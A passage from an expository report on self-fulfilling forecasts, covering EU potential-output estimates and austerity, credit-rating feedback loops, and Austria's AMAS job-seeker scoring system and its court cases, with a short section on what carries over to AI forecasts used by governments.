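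The invented example has a correct public forecast in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense. Suppose that a fifth of the original 4% slump also becomes permanent, which is 0.8% of GDP. If officials forecast a permanent loss of P, the true loss is 0.8 + 0.15P, because the cuts add a permanent loss equal to 15% of the forecast (0.2 × 1.5 × 0.5). Forecast and outcome agree only at about 0.94%. Once the slump is over, new data will contradict the forecast of 4%, whereas every new round of data confirmed the forecast of 0.3 for the unfunded regions. But officials may take years to see that a slump is over, and meanwhile they go on cutting.

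### Whether the estimates were too gloomy

Fatás tested the first step of his argument by comparing successive editions of the IMF's and the Commission's forecasts. He found that when GDP came in 1% below forecast, the estimate of potential output fell by 0.65% to 0.85% within a year. The IMF's estimates for the euro area before 2014 fell by about 1% after a 1% shortfall, but rose by less than 0.2% when GDP beat the forecast by 1%, an increase he could not distinguish from zero.

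Heimberger and Kapeller found that countries' estimated losses of potential output by 2014, measured against pre-crisis trends, correlated almost perfectly with their losses of actual output. Estimated potential output was 36% below trend in Greece and 1% below in Germany. The same pattern would appear if the crisis had destroyed that much capacity, so it doesn't prove that the estimates were wrong.

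Later revisions are better evidence. In a draft of *Potential Output Pessimism and Austerity in the European Union*, Kuang and Mitra (2019) collected the Commission's estimates for Spain. In spring 2012 the Commission estimated that Spanish output in 2011 was 3.8% below potential. Four years later it revised that gap to 5.5%, which means that in 2012 it had overstated the structural deficit by nearly 1% of GDP. Kuang and Mitra report similar upward revisions of potential output for Portugal, Ireland and Greece during the recovery. They also cite Jarociński and Lenza, who found that the output gap that best predicted euro-area inflation was about 6% in 2014, twice the official estimates. Since potential output is by definition the level consistent with steady inflation, this is a fairly direct sign that the official estimates of potential output were too low.

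However, the Commission's later upward revisions count against the strongest version of the self-fulfilling explanation. If the cuts had made the pessimistic forecast entirely true, the Commission would have had no reason to raise its estimates.

### How much damage the cuts did

The best-known evidence on the multiplier is Olivier Blanchard and Daniel Leigh's *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013). It compared the errors in the IMF's spring 2010 forecasts of European countries' growth in 2010 and 2011 with the budget cuts each country was then planning. The IMF already knew about the plans, so if it had judged their effect correctly, its errors would have been unrelated to the size of the cuts. But for each extra 1% of GDP in planned cuts, growth was about 1.1 points lower than forecast. The IMF had apparently assumed a multiplier of about 0.5, so the true one was about 1.6.

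"Pessimism" is an awkward word here, because output came in lower than the IMF had forecast in 2010. Fatás can still be right, since forecasters may have underestimated both what the economy could produce and how much cuts would reduce output. But Blanchard and Leigh's result concerns only the effect of cuts.

Fatás and Summers (2017), in *The Permanent Effects of Fiscal Consolidations*, extended the method to later years. For 22 European countries, they isolated the part of the 2010–11 growth surprise that planned cuts could explain, then examined how output had changed since. For every 1% of GDP lost this way, GDP was about 1.2% below forecast in 2015, and potential output was 1% lower. On the IMF's 2016 projections, potential output would be 1.4% lower by 2021.

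If hysteresis were really as high as 1.4, a forecast of any permanent loss would cause a loss of about the same size, because the product of 1.4, Fatás's multiplier of 1.8 and his tax share of 0.4 is almost exactly 1. Fatás and Summers warn, however, that their long-run figures may include the effect of further cuts in 2012 and 2013, and that the figures for 2021 are forecasts. They also measure lasting damage partly by official estimates of potential output, which fall whenever GDP falls. They reply that if this were the only reason the estimates fell, forecasters should have been predicting a dramatic rebound in Greece, and nobody was. The GDP figures for 2015 are firmer evidence because they are not forecasts. They show that the loss had not faded after four years, but not that it was permanent.

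Fatás and Summers also ask whether the cuts reduced the burden of debt. If a government cuts spending by €1, output falls by μ and tax revenue by μτ, so it borrows only 1 − μτ less. If a fraction η of the lost output never returns, the government then loses τημ in revenue every year. With a multiplier μ of 1.5, a tax share τ of 0.35 and hysteresis η of only 0.05, it borrows 47.5 cents less but permanently loses 2.6 cents a year. With growth of 1% a year, the cut pays for itself only if the government's real interest rate is above about 6.5%. Economists call austerity that fails this test self-defeating, although the forecast behind it may be self-fulfilling.

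Gechert, Horn and Paetz (2017), in *Long-term effects of fiscal stimulus and austerity in Europe*, found a flaw in how both earlier papers measured cuts. The papers used the change in the structural balance, which officials calculate from potential output, so an error in potential output distorts both sides of the comparison. Gechert and colleagues instead used the tax and spending measures that governments had passed, with an estimate of each measure's budgetary effect. With these data, the IMF's underestimate of the multiplier shrank to 0.8 or 0.9, which puts the true multiplier at 1.3 to 1.4. The damage still persisted and grew by about a quarter over five years.

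They found that the result disappeared in forecasts made after 2012. It was weaker in a larger sample of 27 countries, and disappeared there when they excluded Greece, Ireland and Portugal, which were then under bailout programmes. They traced this to Latvia and Lithuania, whose economies had collapsed in 2009, and the result returned when they excluded those two as well. They may be right to treat the Baltic countries as special, but the finding is not very secure because it depends on whether two small economies are in the sample.

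### From gloomy estimates to further cuts

For the forecast to be self-fulfilling, the gloomy estimates must also have caused some of the cuts. Fatás tests this by asking whether countries with worse surprises in 2010–11 tightened their budgets more in 2012–13, and finds that they did. Between April 2010 and April 2012, each 1% shortfall in GDP went with extra planned tightening of about 0.23% of GDP across 23 European countries, though the shortfalls explained only 6% of the differences between countries' plans. The measures governments actually took in those years were more closely related to the shortfalls, at roughly 0.9% of GDP for each 1%.

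This doesn't show that governments were responding to potential output. When Fatás adds potential output to the comparison, he uses the shortfall in GDP to predict how potential output changed. The same shortfall would also reduce tax revenue and worry lenders, so he can't tell whether a government made cuts for those reasons or because the Commission had lowered its estimate.

Kuang and Mitra (2025) isolate the influence of the estimates with a model of the economy in which policymakers learn about potential output from incoming data and set the budget based on what they believe. When Kuang and Mitra run the model without the excessive pessimism, euro-area GDP in 2012 is 4.5% higher.

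In the 2019 draft, the policymakers' estimates give output data from twenty years earlier only about 6% of the weight of the newest figures. Kuang and Mitra chose this weighting to match the large revisions that the Commission made, so the match is no evidence for the model. The model also reproduces the link between larger cuts and disappointing growth across countries, which is more impressive. Their calculations suggest that officials should have given the old data about 70% of the weight of the new, which would have kept potential output higher and the cuts smaller.

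The 4.5% figure depends on Kuang and Mitra's assumption that policymakers aim for a structural balance, which means that a lower estimate of potential output always leads to cuts in their model. The draft's multiplier of about 2 is also above the range that Gechert and colleagues found.

### Rival explanations

Some countries would have made cuts regardless of the Commission's estimates. Greece, Ireland and Portugal had to make them as a condition of their rescue loans, and Fatás and Summers concede that there may have been no alternative where lenders had refused further credit. Fatás also describes a version of the loop that can start without a mistaken forecast. A financial crisis raises debt, markets or lenders force a government to make cuts, the cuts reduce output, and officials then lower their estimates and ask for more cuts. In this version, the estimates can prolong austerity but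 do not begin it. Fatás thinks it very likely that this version and the one that starts with a mistaken forecast were both at work.

The banking crisis and household debts from before 2008 would also have depressed growth for years, perhaps most in the countries that made the biggest cuts. Gechert and colleagues checked for this by adding other possible causes to the comparison one at a time, because 21 countries are too few to test them all together. The effect of the cuts remained after controlling for either a banking crisis or household debt in 2007. The short-run effect also remained after controlling for the price of insuring a government's bonds against default, a measure of market pressure. The evidence for a lasting effect was weaker with this control, and with the older measure of cuts it was no longer statistically significant.

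The crisis must also have destroyed some capacity. Spain had built far more houses than it could sell, and its unemployed builders could not quickly move to other work. Heimberger and Kapeller show how hard it is to produce an unbiased estimate. They recalculated the figures as if potential output had kept growing at its pre-crisis rate. On that assumption, Spain's output in 2014 was 25% below potential instead of the official 7%, and its adjusted budget had a surplus of 7.7% of GDP instead of a deficit of 2.2%. They admit that readers may find such gaps implausible and explain that the boom had inflated the pre-crisis trend. The right figures presumably lie between theirs and the official ones.

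Countries that made larger cuts tended to have larger losses, and the controls make it unlikely that the banking crisis explains all of this. But the Commission applied the same method to every country, so comparing them can't show what would have happened if they had all used better estimates. The argument that pessimistic estimates, and not only cuts, prolonged the slump therefore depends much more on models like Kuang and Mitra's.

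### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Heimberger and Kapeller argue that the same estimates made the boom before 2008 worse. As Spain's housing boom brought unemployment down, the Commission lowered its estimate of normal unemployment, so growth fed by private debt looked like lasting progress. In spring 2005, the Commission estimated that Spain's economy would run slightly above capacity in 2006. By autumn 2007, it estimated that the economy had run slightly below capacity that year. This revision raised Spain's adjusted budget surplus for 2006 by only 0.3% of GDP, from 1.8% to 2.1%. The government was already in surplus and had little reason to notice the change, and Heimberger and Kapeller don't show that it spent more as a result. Their argument that the estimates reassured officials who might otherwise have worried about private debt is more plausible.

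Beaudry and Willems (2022), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, used a better test of a forecast's effect. A mission chief leads the IMF's work in each country. Some chiefs are habitually more optimistic than others, and which country gets which chief is partly a matter of chance, so Beaudry and Willems could compare countries whose forecasts differed for reasons unrelated to their economies. The sample covered 189 countries between 1990 and 2016, according to Wealth Professional's *Economic pride comes before a fall, says IMF paper*. Over-optimistic growth forecasts led to contractions a few years later, apparently because governments and private borrowers took on too much debt. Growth may rise at first, so an optimistic forecast can help to fulfil itself for a while before the debt leads to a contraction.

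Officials who responded to the euro crisis by simply raising their estimates would therefore risk a different kind of damage. Beaudry and Willems's result suggests that a gloomier forecaster could spare a country a later recession, but this does not necessarily contradict Fatás's result. They averaged over many countries and more than two decades, whereas Fatás studied a deep slump in which interest rates were near zero and central banks could do little to offset budget cuts. Neither Fatás nor Kuang and Mitra had anything like the chance assignment of mission chiefs to separate the Commission's estimates from the state of the economies.

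## Credit ratings and the borrowers they rate

Credit ratings allow better tests than growth estimates because agencies sometimes change a rating for reasons unrelated to the borrower. A rating is a forecast of whether a company or government will repay its debts in full and on time. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. Their grades run from AAA down to D for default, with small differences in lettering, and each step is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade, or "junk".

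In *Rating Agencies*, Url (2012) explains that a committee votes on each government's rating, looking three to five years ahead and judging the country against others. The agency doesn't state a probability of default, so nobody can check whether BBB borrowers default as often as it expected. The ranking can still be checked. Pakistan, Ecuador, Argentina and Moldova all defaulted between 1999 and 2002, and the agencies had placed all four in speculative grade at least a year earlier. This record would look just as good if the poor ratings had helped to cause the defaults.

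### From a downgrade to a default

Investors may take a downgrade as news and ask for a higher interest rate, and funds whose rules forbid junk bonds must sell if the downgrade takes a bond to junk. Forced sales lower the bond's price and raise its yield, the return a new buyer earns, which is roughly the rate the borrower must pay on its next loan. Many loan contracts also contain rating triggers, clauses that raise the interest rate or demand early repayment after a downgrade. Forced sales and triggers are both forms of hardwiring. Higher interest and early repayment make default more likely, which is what the lower rating forecast.

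*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) cites a 2002 Moody's survey in which 87.5% of firms reported rating triggers in their contracts. The energy company Enron had several when it collapsed in December 2001. That month, S&P said it did not usually take triggers into account, since it made little sense to lower a rating because the rating might be lowered. Manso points out that this policy leads to inaccurate ratings, because two otherwise equal firms with different triggers will default at different times. S&P corrected its position in 2004, though it still had questions about the circularity.

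For a government, higher interest rates take effect slowly. Suppose a country owes 100% of its GDP and refinances a seventh of the debt each year. If a downgrade raises the rate on refinanced debt by one percentage point, the country's annual interest bill rises by 0.14% of GDP in the first year and takes seven years to rise by 1% of GDP. The quicker danger is that lenders refuse to refinance the debt at all.

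*Endogenous Credit Ratings* (Jorge, 2012) models how a downgrade can cause a government to default. Each lender wants to lend again only if enough others do, since otherwise the government cannot repay. When its finances are clearly strong or clearly weak, nearly all lenders make the same choice. Near the borderline, they have to guess what the others will do, and a rating helps because everyone can see it and knows that everyone else can. Lenders therefore give the rating more weight than its information deserves, and a small downgrade can cause a default by a government that could otherwise have repaid. *Credit Ratings and Investments* (Bayona, Peia and Vlahu, 2023) found a similar effect in the laboratory. Ratings changed participants' decisions mainly by changing what they expected other investors to do, and less by changing what they thought of the firms.

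### Two accurate ratings for the same firm

In Manso's model, a firm's interest payments rise when its rating falls. Its income fluctuates, and its owners keep paying the lenders until income drops so low that they would rather give up the firm. Higher interest payments make them give up sooner. The rating agency aims only to be accurate. Each grade stands for a range of default probabilities over a fixed period, so the agency must be stricter with a firm whose owners will give up sooner.

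If the agency becomes stricter, the firm pays more and defaults sooner, which makes the stricter ratings accurate. Manso proves that at least one accurate way of rating the firm always exists. When there are several, he calls the most lenient one soft and the harshest one tough. An analyst can find both by a process much like the retraining of the regional forecasts. She starts with the most generous ratings possible, works out when the firm would default, and corrects the ratings to match. Repeating these steps leads to the soft ratings. Starting with the harshest ratings possible leads to the tough ones.

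Manso gives a numerical example of a firm with two possible ratings, whose income tends to return to an average of 1 a year. Its after-tax interest is 0.75 a year with the higher rating and 1.3 with the lower one, and it loses a fifth of its value if it goes bankrupt. The expected loss from bankruptcy is close to zero under the soft ratings and about 10% of the firm's value under the tough ratings. The example is extreme, since the lower rating raises the firm's interest by 73%, to more than its average income. It shows that the choice between two accurate ratings can matter a great deal, but probably few downgrades are this expensive.

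Whether more than one rating could be accurate also depends on the kind of firm. A firm with fixed interest payments has only one accurate rating, because its rating does not affect its costs. In Manso's other worked case, the firm's income does not tend to return to an average, and again only one rating is accurate, even though the interest rate depends on the rating.

Competition between agencies can make things worse. Contracts differ on which agency's rating counts when the agencies disagree. In a sample of 50 bank loans that Manso cites, 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average. Suppose the lowest rating counts and two agencies are lenient. If one turns harsh, the firm's interest bill rises and it defaults sooner, which makes the harsh rating accurate and the lenient one wrong. Competition therefore leaves only harsh ratings. If the highest rating counts, the same reasoning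 favours lenient ones.

The final version, Manso (2013), keeps the conclusion that a small shock can cause a downgrade of several notches, or immediate default, even when the agency tries to be accurate. This can happen when the shock removes the soft solution and leaves only the tough one. In 2002 Moody's began testing whether firms could survive if all their rating triggers went off. Manso objects that a firm may fail such a test only because a tough solution exists. If the agency kept to the soft solution, the firm would survive and the higher rating would be accurate.

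Manso proposes giving agencies a small stake in borrowers' survival, for example by having each borrower pay its agency a small fee until it defaults. Borrowers already pay for most ratings, which critics regard as a conflict of interest. His argument relies on bankruptcy being the only source of waste in his model. In *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments*, Goldstein and Huang (2020) let the firm choose its investments too, and conclude that inflated ratings can do harm by allowing more weak firms to take desperate gambles.

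### The dispute over the euro crisis

Whether governments were caught in such a loop became a political question in 2010, when the agencies repeatedly downgraded Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain. Economists tried to answer it with data on ratings and spreads, the extra yield a government pays compared with Germany.

Gärtner, Griesbach and Jung (2011), in *PIGS or Lambs?*, argued that the downgrades went too far. They estimated how Fitch's ratings of 26 rich countries from 1999 to 2010 normally depended on income, growth, debt, deficits, inflation and past interest rates. In 2009 and 2010, Fitch rated the four countries 2.3 notches lower than this pattern predicted, or 1.3 notches lower once the comparison allowed for lasting differences between countries. Each unexplained notch was associated with spreads 1.35 percentage points higher, so a markdown of 2.3 notches corresponds to about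 three points, enough to hurt any government with large debts.

The three-point figure is weak evidence that the ratings raised these countries' interest rates. By construction, the markdown is 2.3 notches for these four countries in these two years and zero for everyone else, so its estimated effect would include that of anything else that raised their rates at the time, such as fears that Fitch and the investors shared. The smaller differences between actual and predicted ratings are more informative because they varied from country to country. Each notch of difference went with a spread 0.23 to 0.33 points higher. Even so, Fitch may have known things that the formula left out, such as how much the Irish government would have to spend on its banks. Gärtner and colleagues accept that their result depends heavily on using the right formula.

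Afonso, Furceri and Gomes, in *Credit ratings and the Euro Area sovereign debt crisis*, used daily data for 24 EU countries between 1995 and 2010 to study what happens within days of a rating announcement. Spreads rose by 0.08 points on average in the two days around a downgrade or a warning of one, while good news had almost no effect. Changes in ratings helped to predict later changes in spreads, and vice versa. Afonso and colleagues call this two-way causality, but their test controlled only for share prices, because figures on debt and growth are not published daily. The same pattern could appear if news reached investors and agencies at different speeds.

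Aizenman, Binici and Hutchison (2013), in *Credit Ratings and the Pricing of Sovereign Debt during the Euro Crisis*, used monthly data for 26 EU countries, which let them control for more, including world commodity prices and market uncertainty. An upgrade lowered the annual cost of insuring a government's debt against default by about 0.45% of the amount insured, much more than the two-day effect. A month gives investors longer to respond, but it also includes more unrelated news. The response was modest and similar everywhere before the crisis, then became much stronger in Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain during it. Apart from the lowest grades, it was strongest around BB+, just below investment grade, where rules against holding junk bonds should have the most effect.

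Url estimated how credit ratings and spreads affected each other, using 94 rating changes in Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain between December 1994 and July 2011. When a country's spread had widened by one point since its last rating change, the agency cut the rating by about 1.3 notches. Each notch widened the spread by 0.2 points after one month and 0.5 points after three. A one-point increase in the spread therefore led to a further increase of 0.26 to 0.65 points, which Url concluded was too small to start a vicious circle.

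His figures rule out a runaway spiral, because each round is smaller than the last, but they imply that an initial rise of one point would grow to between 1.4 and 2.9 points if the rounds continued. The figures are also averages over nearly seventeen mostly calm years, and they treat upgrades and downgrades alike, although Afonso and colleagues found that bad news matters much more. With agencies cutting 1.3 notches for each point, each round would be larger than the last if a notch added more than 0.77 points to the spread. Aizenman and colleagues found evidence that the response rose sharply in the crisis, so some countries may have passed that level for a time.

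Greece defaulted in 2012, the first EU government to do so. None of these economists estimated how likely Greece would have been to default with a better rating.

### Ratings that changed when the borrower had not

All the euro-crisis comparisons have the same weakness. Agencies downgrade governments that are in trouble, and trouble raises interest rates even without a downgrade. Economists have avoided this problem by studying cases in which the rating, or its legal effect, changed for some other reason.

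Manso describes several cases in which bond prices moved after a change in ratings or in the rules that use them. In April 1982 Moody's split its broad grades into finer ones, such as A into A1, A2 and A3, and Kliger and Sarig found that yields moved in the direction of the new label, though investors also learned more about Moody's opinion from the finer grades. In two other cases the ratings stayed the same. In 2005 Lehman Brothers changed how its bond indices classed bonds on which the agencies disagreed, which moved some bonds from junk to investment grade, and their owners made unusual gains. When regulators began to accept ratings from a fourth agency, Dominion, yields fell for firms that it rated more highly than the other recognised agencies did. Since investors could already see these ratings, the price changes probably came from the rules attached to them.

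*The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) uses a different rule to study what firms do after a downgrade. Agencies rarely rate a company above its home government, so when they downgrade the government, they tend to downgrade companies that share its rating, however healthy those companies are. This ceiling doesn't affect companies rated below the government, which operate in the same troubled economy and so make a good comparison group.

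The data covered non-financial firms affected by government downgrades between 1990 and 2013, drawn from 80 countries. Almeida and colleagues matched firms at or above the government's rating with similar firms below it, taking account of size, industry and the length of their debts. Gillum (2017), in a digest also titled *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings*, reports these changes after a government downgrade:

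| | Firms at or above the government's rating | Similar firms below it |
|---|---|---|
| Net investment, in points of invested capital | down 8.9 | down 2.6 |
| Net new borrowing, in points of total assets | down 5.1 | down 2.3 |

The firms at the ceiling, which had been investing more than 26% of their capital a year, cut investment by about a third. Their bond yields rose by 0.34 percentage points more than the other group's within three months, and by 0.61 points more within six. A weak economy is unlikely to explain this, because a recession would normally hurt the weaker firms more. Almeida and colleagues also found that the two groups behaved alike when governments were in financial difficulty but the agencies did not downgrade them.

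The main limit is the small sample of 73 yearly observations of firms at the ceiling and 53 of firms below it. A country's highest-rated companies may also differ from the rest in ways that matching misses. For instance, investors might expect a desperate government to tax them first. Almeida and colleagues checked for state ownership and for "national champions" with close ties to the government, and the result held. Company accounts after a downgrade also need some caution because, according to *Taking a Big Bath upon a Sovereign Downgrade*, firms at the ceiling push their reported earnings down by 1.3% to 1.7% of total assets. Their profits may therefore look worse than they are, though spending on buildings and machinery is harder to disguise.

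Adelino and Ferreira (2014) made the same comparison for banks. After a government downgrade, banks at the ceiling cut lending and raised the interest margins on their loans by more than similar banks below it. They also cut lending to foreign borrowers. Weak demand for loans at home could not explain the cut in foreign lending, so the cause was probably the banks' own difficulty in raising money. This suggests another way a government's downgrade can help fulfil itself. If the country's banks lend less, firms invest less and the government collects less tax. Adelino and Ferreira measured the change in lending, but not its effects on investment or tax revenue.

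The ceiling cases all begin with a government in trouble, but in 2010 Moody's changed the ratings of American towns, counties and states for a different reason. It had long rated them on a stricter scale than companies, and they defaulted far less often than companies with the same rating. When Moody's moved them to its global scale, many rose by up to three notches, though it said its view of their finances had not changed. Those whose ratings stayed the same provided a comparison group.

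Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018), in *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing*, found that the upgraded governments could then borrow more cheaply. Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2017), in *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, found that the upgrades allowed local governments to borrow and spend more, and that the extra spending raised local employment and income. Each extra dollar added an estimated $1.90 to local income, and each job cost about $20,000 a year.

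This is probably the clearest evidence that a rating can change a public body's decisions, but the two groups were not identical to begin with, because governments already rated Aaa, Moody's top grade, could not rise. Investors who had not realised that the old scale was stricter may also have learned something true from the change. The upgrades came soon after a deep recession, when many people were out of work and public spending had more effect than usual, so the same upgrades in a boom might have created far fewer jobs.

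Neither the ceiling nor the new scale is evidence that ratings make themselves accurate. A downgraded company that borrows and invests less may become poorer in the long run, but it could be less likely to default in the next few years. An upgraded town gains a stronger local economy but also a larger debt. These ratings were performative, but whether they were self-fulfilling depends on which of the opposing effects was larger, and that has not been measured.

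### The reply that agencies only report bad news

Defenders of the agencies say downgrades come too late to cause anything, and Url cites a good deal of support for this. Carmen Reinhart found in 2002 that ratings consistently failed to predict currency crises, and that agencies usually downgraded a government after its crisis began. González-Rozada and Levy Yeyati (2008) found that emerging countries' spreads rose markedly before a downgrade and hardly moved afterwards.

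Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz (1999) concluded that the rating agencies failed to foresee the Asian crisis of 1997–98 and then downgraded countries by more than their economies justified. Mora (2006) disputed that the downgrades were excessive, arguing that ratings were too high before the crisis, about right during it, and slower to rise afterwards than the recovery warranted. Both conclusions depend on estimates of what the right ratings would have been, which is the same difficulty Gärtner and colleagues face.

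Late downgrades are strong evidence against the claim that rating agencies start crises. A late downgrade can still make a crisis worse, especially if it triggers clauses in the borrower's contracts or forces funds to sell. Afonso and colleagues found little sign that European bond yields had moved in the 30 or 60 days before an announcement, so not every downgrade comes after the market has reacted. Agencies may also be late partly because they fear making a borrower's problems worse. Manso cites evidence from Kraft (2010) that they are reluctant to downgrade firms whose contracts contain such clauses.

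The reply weakens the evidence from the timing of ratings and spreads, including the two-way causality that Afonso and colleagues found. It weakens the ceiling studies much less, because the same old news about the country applied to firms on both sides of the ceiling. It does not apply to the recalibration, which was not a response to news about the towns. The best-supported findings are therefore that ratings affect the cost of borrowing and what borrowers do with the money. The claim that excessive downgrades drove euro-area governments towards default is much less well supported.

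Slow rating changes also do harm in good times. Greece's rating rose in steps until 2003, and the downgrades began only in early 2009. A rating that stays high while a country's finances worsen is a forecast of no change, and it helps keep credit cheap. Like the over-optimistic growth forecasts that Beaudry and Willems studied, it may sustain current conditions for a while and make the eventual fall steeper.

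### What carries over to AI forecasts

Most credit ratings, like most AI forecasts, come from a few companies and reach a great many users, so one company's error can affect many decisions at once. Having several suppliers may be less protection than it seems. Url found that when an agency's rating differed from the average of the other two, its next change tended to be towards that average. The agencies may have been copying each other or responding to the same facts. AI companies train their systems on much of the same text, which could produce similar agreement without any copying.

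Trust also plays a role with AI forecasts, though researchers have yet to measure how far officials trust them. In the credit market, people had reasons to act on a rating they doubted, because rules and contracts required it or because they expected others to act on it. The Lehman and Dominion changes had their effects through such rules. An AI forecast that an official may freely ignore should have less power than a rating. If a government required that an AI score decide who gets a grant, the score would have the same kind of power that regulators gave to ratings, and that American legislators voted in 2010 to remove.

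A rating is powerful partly because it is public. Jorge's lenders react strongly because each of them knows that the others have seen the same grade. When an adviser privately asks an AI system for a forecast, the answer may sway a minister, but it would not set off a run because nobody else has seen it. A rating also directly affects the price of borrowing, and few public decisions respond as quickly as a bond market.

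Private AI advice is also harder to study than a published rating, but the Moody's recalibration suggests a way to do it. When a supplier replaces its model, the forecasts may change overnight even though conditions in the world have not. If governments kept records of their questions and the answers they received, researchers could compare decisions made just before and just after the switch.

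## Risk scores in public services

Employment offices, police forces and schools have scored people or places to decide who gets training, patrols or extra attention. Critics say the scores keep people in their current circumstances, but the mechanism and the quality of the evidence differ from one service to another. Public agencies usually score everybody from the start, so researchers seldom have a comparison group like the one economists had when Moody's rescaled its ratings of American towns and some ratings did not change.

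### Job-seekers in Austria

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a scoring system for unemployed people in 2016. It called the system AMAS, a German abbreviation for "labour market opportunities assistance system", and planned to make it compulsory for its advisers from January 2021. The country's supreme administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) listed the data behind each score in its judgment *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023): age group, sex, nationality group, education, health problems, care duties, occupation, past career, the regional job market and time registered with the AMS. The software used these to calculate the chance that a person would work a certain number of days within a set period. It left out motivation, addiction, debts and housing.

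The score placed each job seeker in a group with high, medium or low job prospects, though advisers could overrule it. The middle group would get the most support. Officials thought this was the best use of money because a little help could make these people employable, while the low group would need much more to reach the same point (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2022, *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers*).

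Accounts of what the low group would lose differ. Zezulka and Genin's *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (2024) describes "only limited support". *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) reports that the AMS expected these people to need more support and would refer them to another facility. The most specific account, PPC Land's trade-press report on a later court case, *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, states that the low group kept access to 90–95% of support measures but not to expensive specialist training. The AMS would therefore still have supported these people, but it might have refused some of them the help that would have made the most difference.

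An invented example shows how refusing people training could make their low scores come true. Suppose an employment office bars people from specialist training if their predicted chance of finding work is below 30%. In one group of job-seekers, 35% find work with the training and 20% without it. Advisers used to train a quarter of the group, so the old records show about 24% finding work. The model therefore predicts 24%, the office stops training them, and 20% find work. An auditor might well blame the small shortfall on a weak job market, and the next version of the model would predict 20%. Had the office trained the whole group, 35% would have found work and the next version would have scored them above the cut-off. Like the regions that got money only if they looked promising, this group has two forecasts that would prove accurate, 20% if the office refuses them training and 35% if it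 trains them all.

In their lecture slides *Prediction, Projection and Performativity*, Genin and Zezulka ask what would follow if the people with the worst scores were simply those who had been given the least effective programmes in the past. They also describe an opposite case, in which better care led to a lower risk score. A model built on hospital records found that asthma lowered the risk of death for patients with pneumonia. This was true because hospitals often sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the score to decide whom to send home, they would have withdrawn the care that kept the risk low, and the forecast would have become wrong. In both cases, an accurate score reflects the help people received in the past, and the agency withdraws help because of the score.

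### Simulations of scoring the unemployed

Zezulka and Genin tested the Austrian approach on Swiss records from 2003, when caseworkers assigned people to programmes at their discretion. They estimated how each of six programmes would have changed each person's risk of staying unemployed for a year. Vocational and computer courses cut the risk by about 11 percentage points on average, while job-search programmes, the most common kind, raised it by about three.

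They then ranked 32,148 people by predicted risk and filled the available places in two ways. The Austrian rule started with people in the middle of the ranking, from the 30th to the 70th percentile, and put everyone else at the back of the queue. The other rule, based on practice in Flanders, started with the people at highest risk. These are the results when each person got the most effective programme that still had room:

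| Places available | Rule | Long-term unemployment | Gap between women and men, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2003 | Austrian | 38.6% | 3.4 |
| As in 2003 | Flemish | 38.6% | 3.2 |
| Five times as many | Austrian | 34.6% | 1.2 |
| Five times as many | Flemish | 34.6% | 0.9 |

Putting the hardest cases last brought no savings, which undermines the efficiency argument for the Austrian rule. It also did little measurable harm, and the number of places mattered far more than the order in which people got them. Assigning people to the best programme for them rather than a random one lowered long-term unemployment by about 1.5 percentage points, even with the 2003 number of places.

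Zezulka and Genin's attempt to make the scores fairer preserved the inequality between men and women. In the original data, long-term unemployment was 3.9 points higher among women than men. When they adjusted the scores to detect men and women at risk equally often, women's scores fell and women got fewer places on the effective courses. The gap under the Flemish rule was then 4.1 points.

This simulation covers one round of decisions and assumes that the policy does not change the characteristics of people who become unemployed later. But someone who is refused training this year may lose their next job and come back with a worse record and a lower score. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that the assumption is not strictly true, and they hope the effect is small because far more people are employed than unemployed.

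Scher and colleagues simulated an employment service over many rounds, using an invented population of two groups with unequal average skills. The service predicts who will find work quickly from only some of each person's skills, gives help that raises skills, and refits its model as its records grow. The gap between the groups was about the same whether the service targeted its help or helped everyone equally. When the service helped only people with good prospects, the gap shrank less but did not widen.

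The service's scores had almost no effect on the gap unless they took account of a person's group. But when they did, between 10% and 20% of the people labelled low-prospect had good prospects and got the label only because of their group. This proportion roughly doubled when employers were biased.

These results are reassuring about a runaway loop, but the simulation's assumptions rule out the most likely ways a low score could do lasting damage. The simulation has enough jobs for everyone with the right skills, and long-term unemployment does not itself put employers off. People who find work leave the pool of jobseekers for good, so nobody returns with a damaged record. Scher and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, not a study of AMAS.

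### The Austrian court cases

In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned the use of AMAS from January 2021, partly because it found no law that allowed the AMS to profile people in this way. It also argued that the system broke the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect people. The AMS replied that its advisers made the final decision, and the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020.

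Three years later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court quashed that ruling. The court followed a judgment by the EU's Court of Justice on the German credit bureau SCHUFA, whose low scores led banks to refuse a loan in nearly every case. Under that judgment, a score can count as an automated decision even if a person makes the final decision, as long as the score largely determines it. The lower court had not established how much weight advisers would give the AMAS score, so it had to hear the case again.

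In September 2025, the lower court sided with the AMS a second time. According to PPC Land, it found that advisers had to interview each job-seeker and could correct the score, that the software could not overwrite their corrections, and that managers could check whether advisers were routinely accepting scores. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as supporting continued use of the tool and notes that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

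But the AMS had nothing left to use, because the ban had forced it to delete all its AMAS data in autumn 2020. This destroyed most of an investment of about €2.5 million. In *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the Austrian news site VOL.AT quoted AMS head Johannes Kopf as saying that the AMS would not revive the system and that today one would probably use AI instead.

The courts asked how far the score determines the adviser's choice, and the answer also affects whether the score could be self-fulfilling. Guidelines and training are weak evidence, since an adviser short of time may accept a score whatever the guidelines require. Much better evidence could have come from the voluntary pilot that the AMS had run since late 2018, by counting how often advisers changed the score and tracking what happened to the people whose scores they changed. The scores have been deleted, so nobody can now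 match them with people's later employment.

### Patrols and crime records

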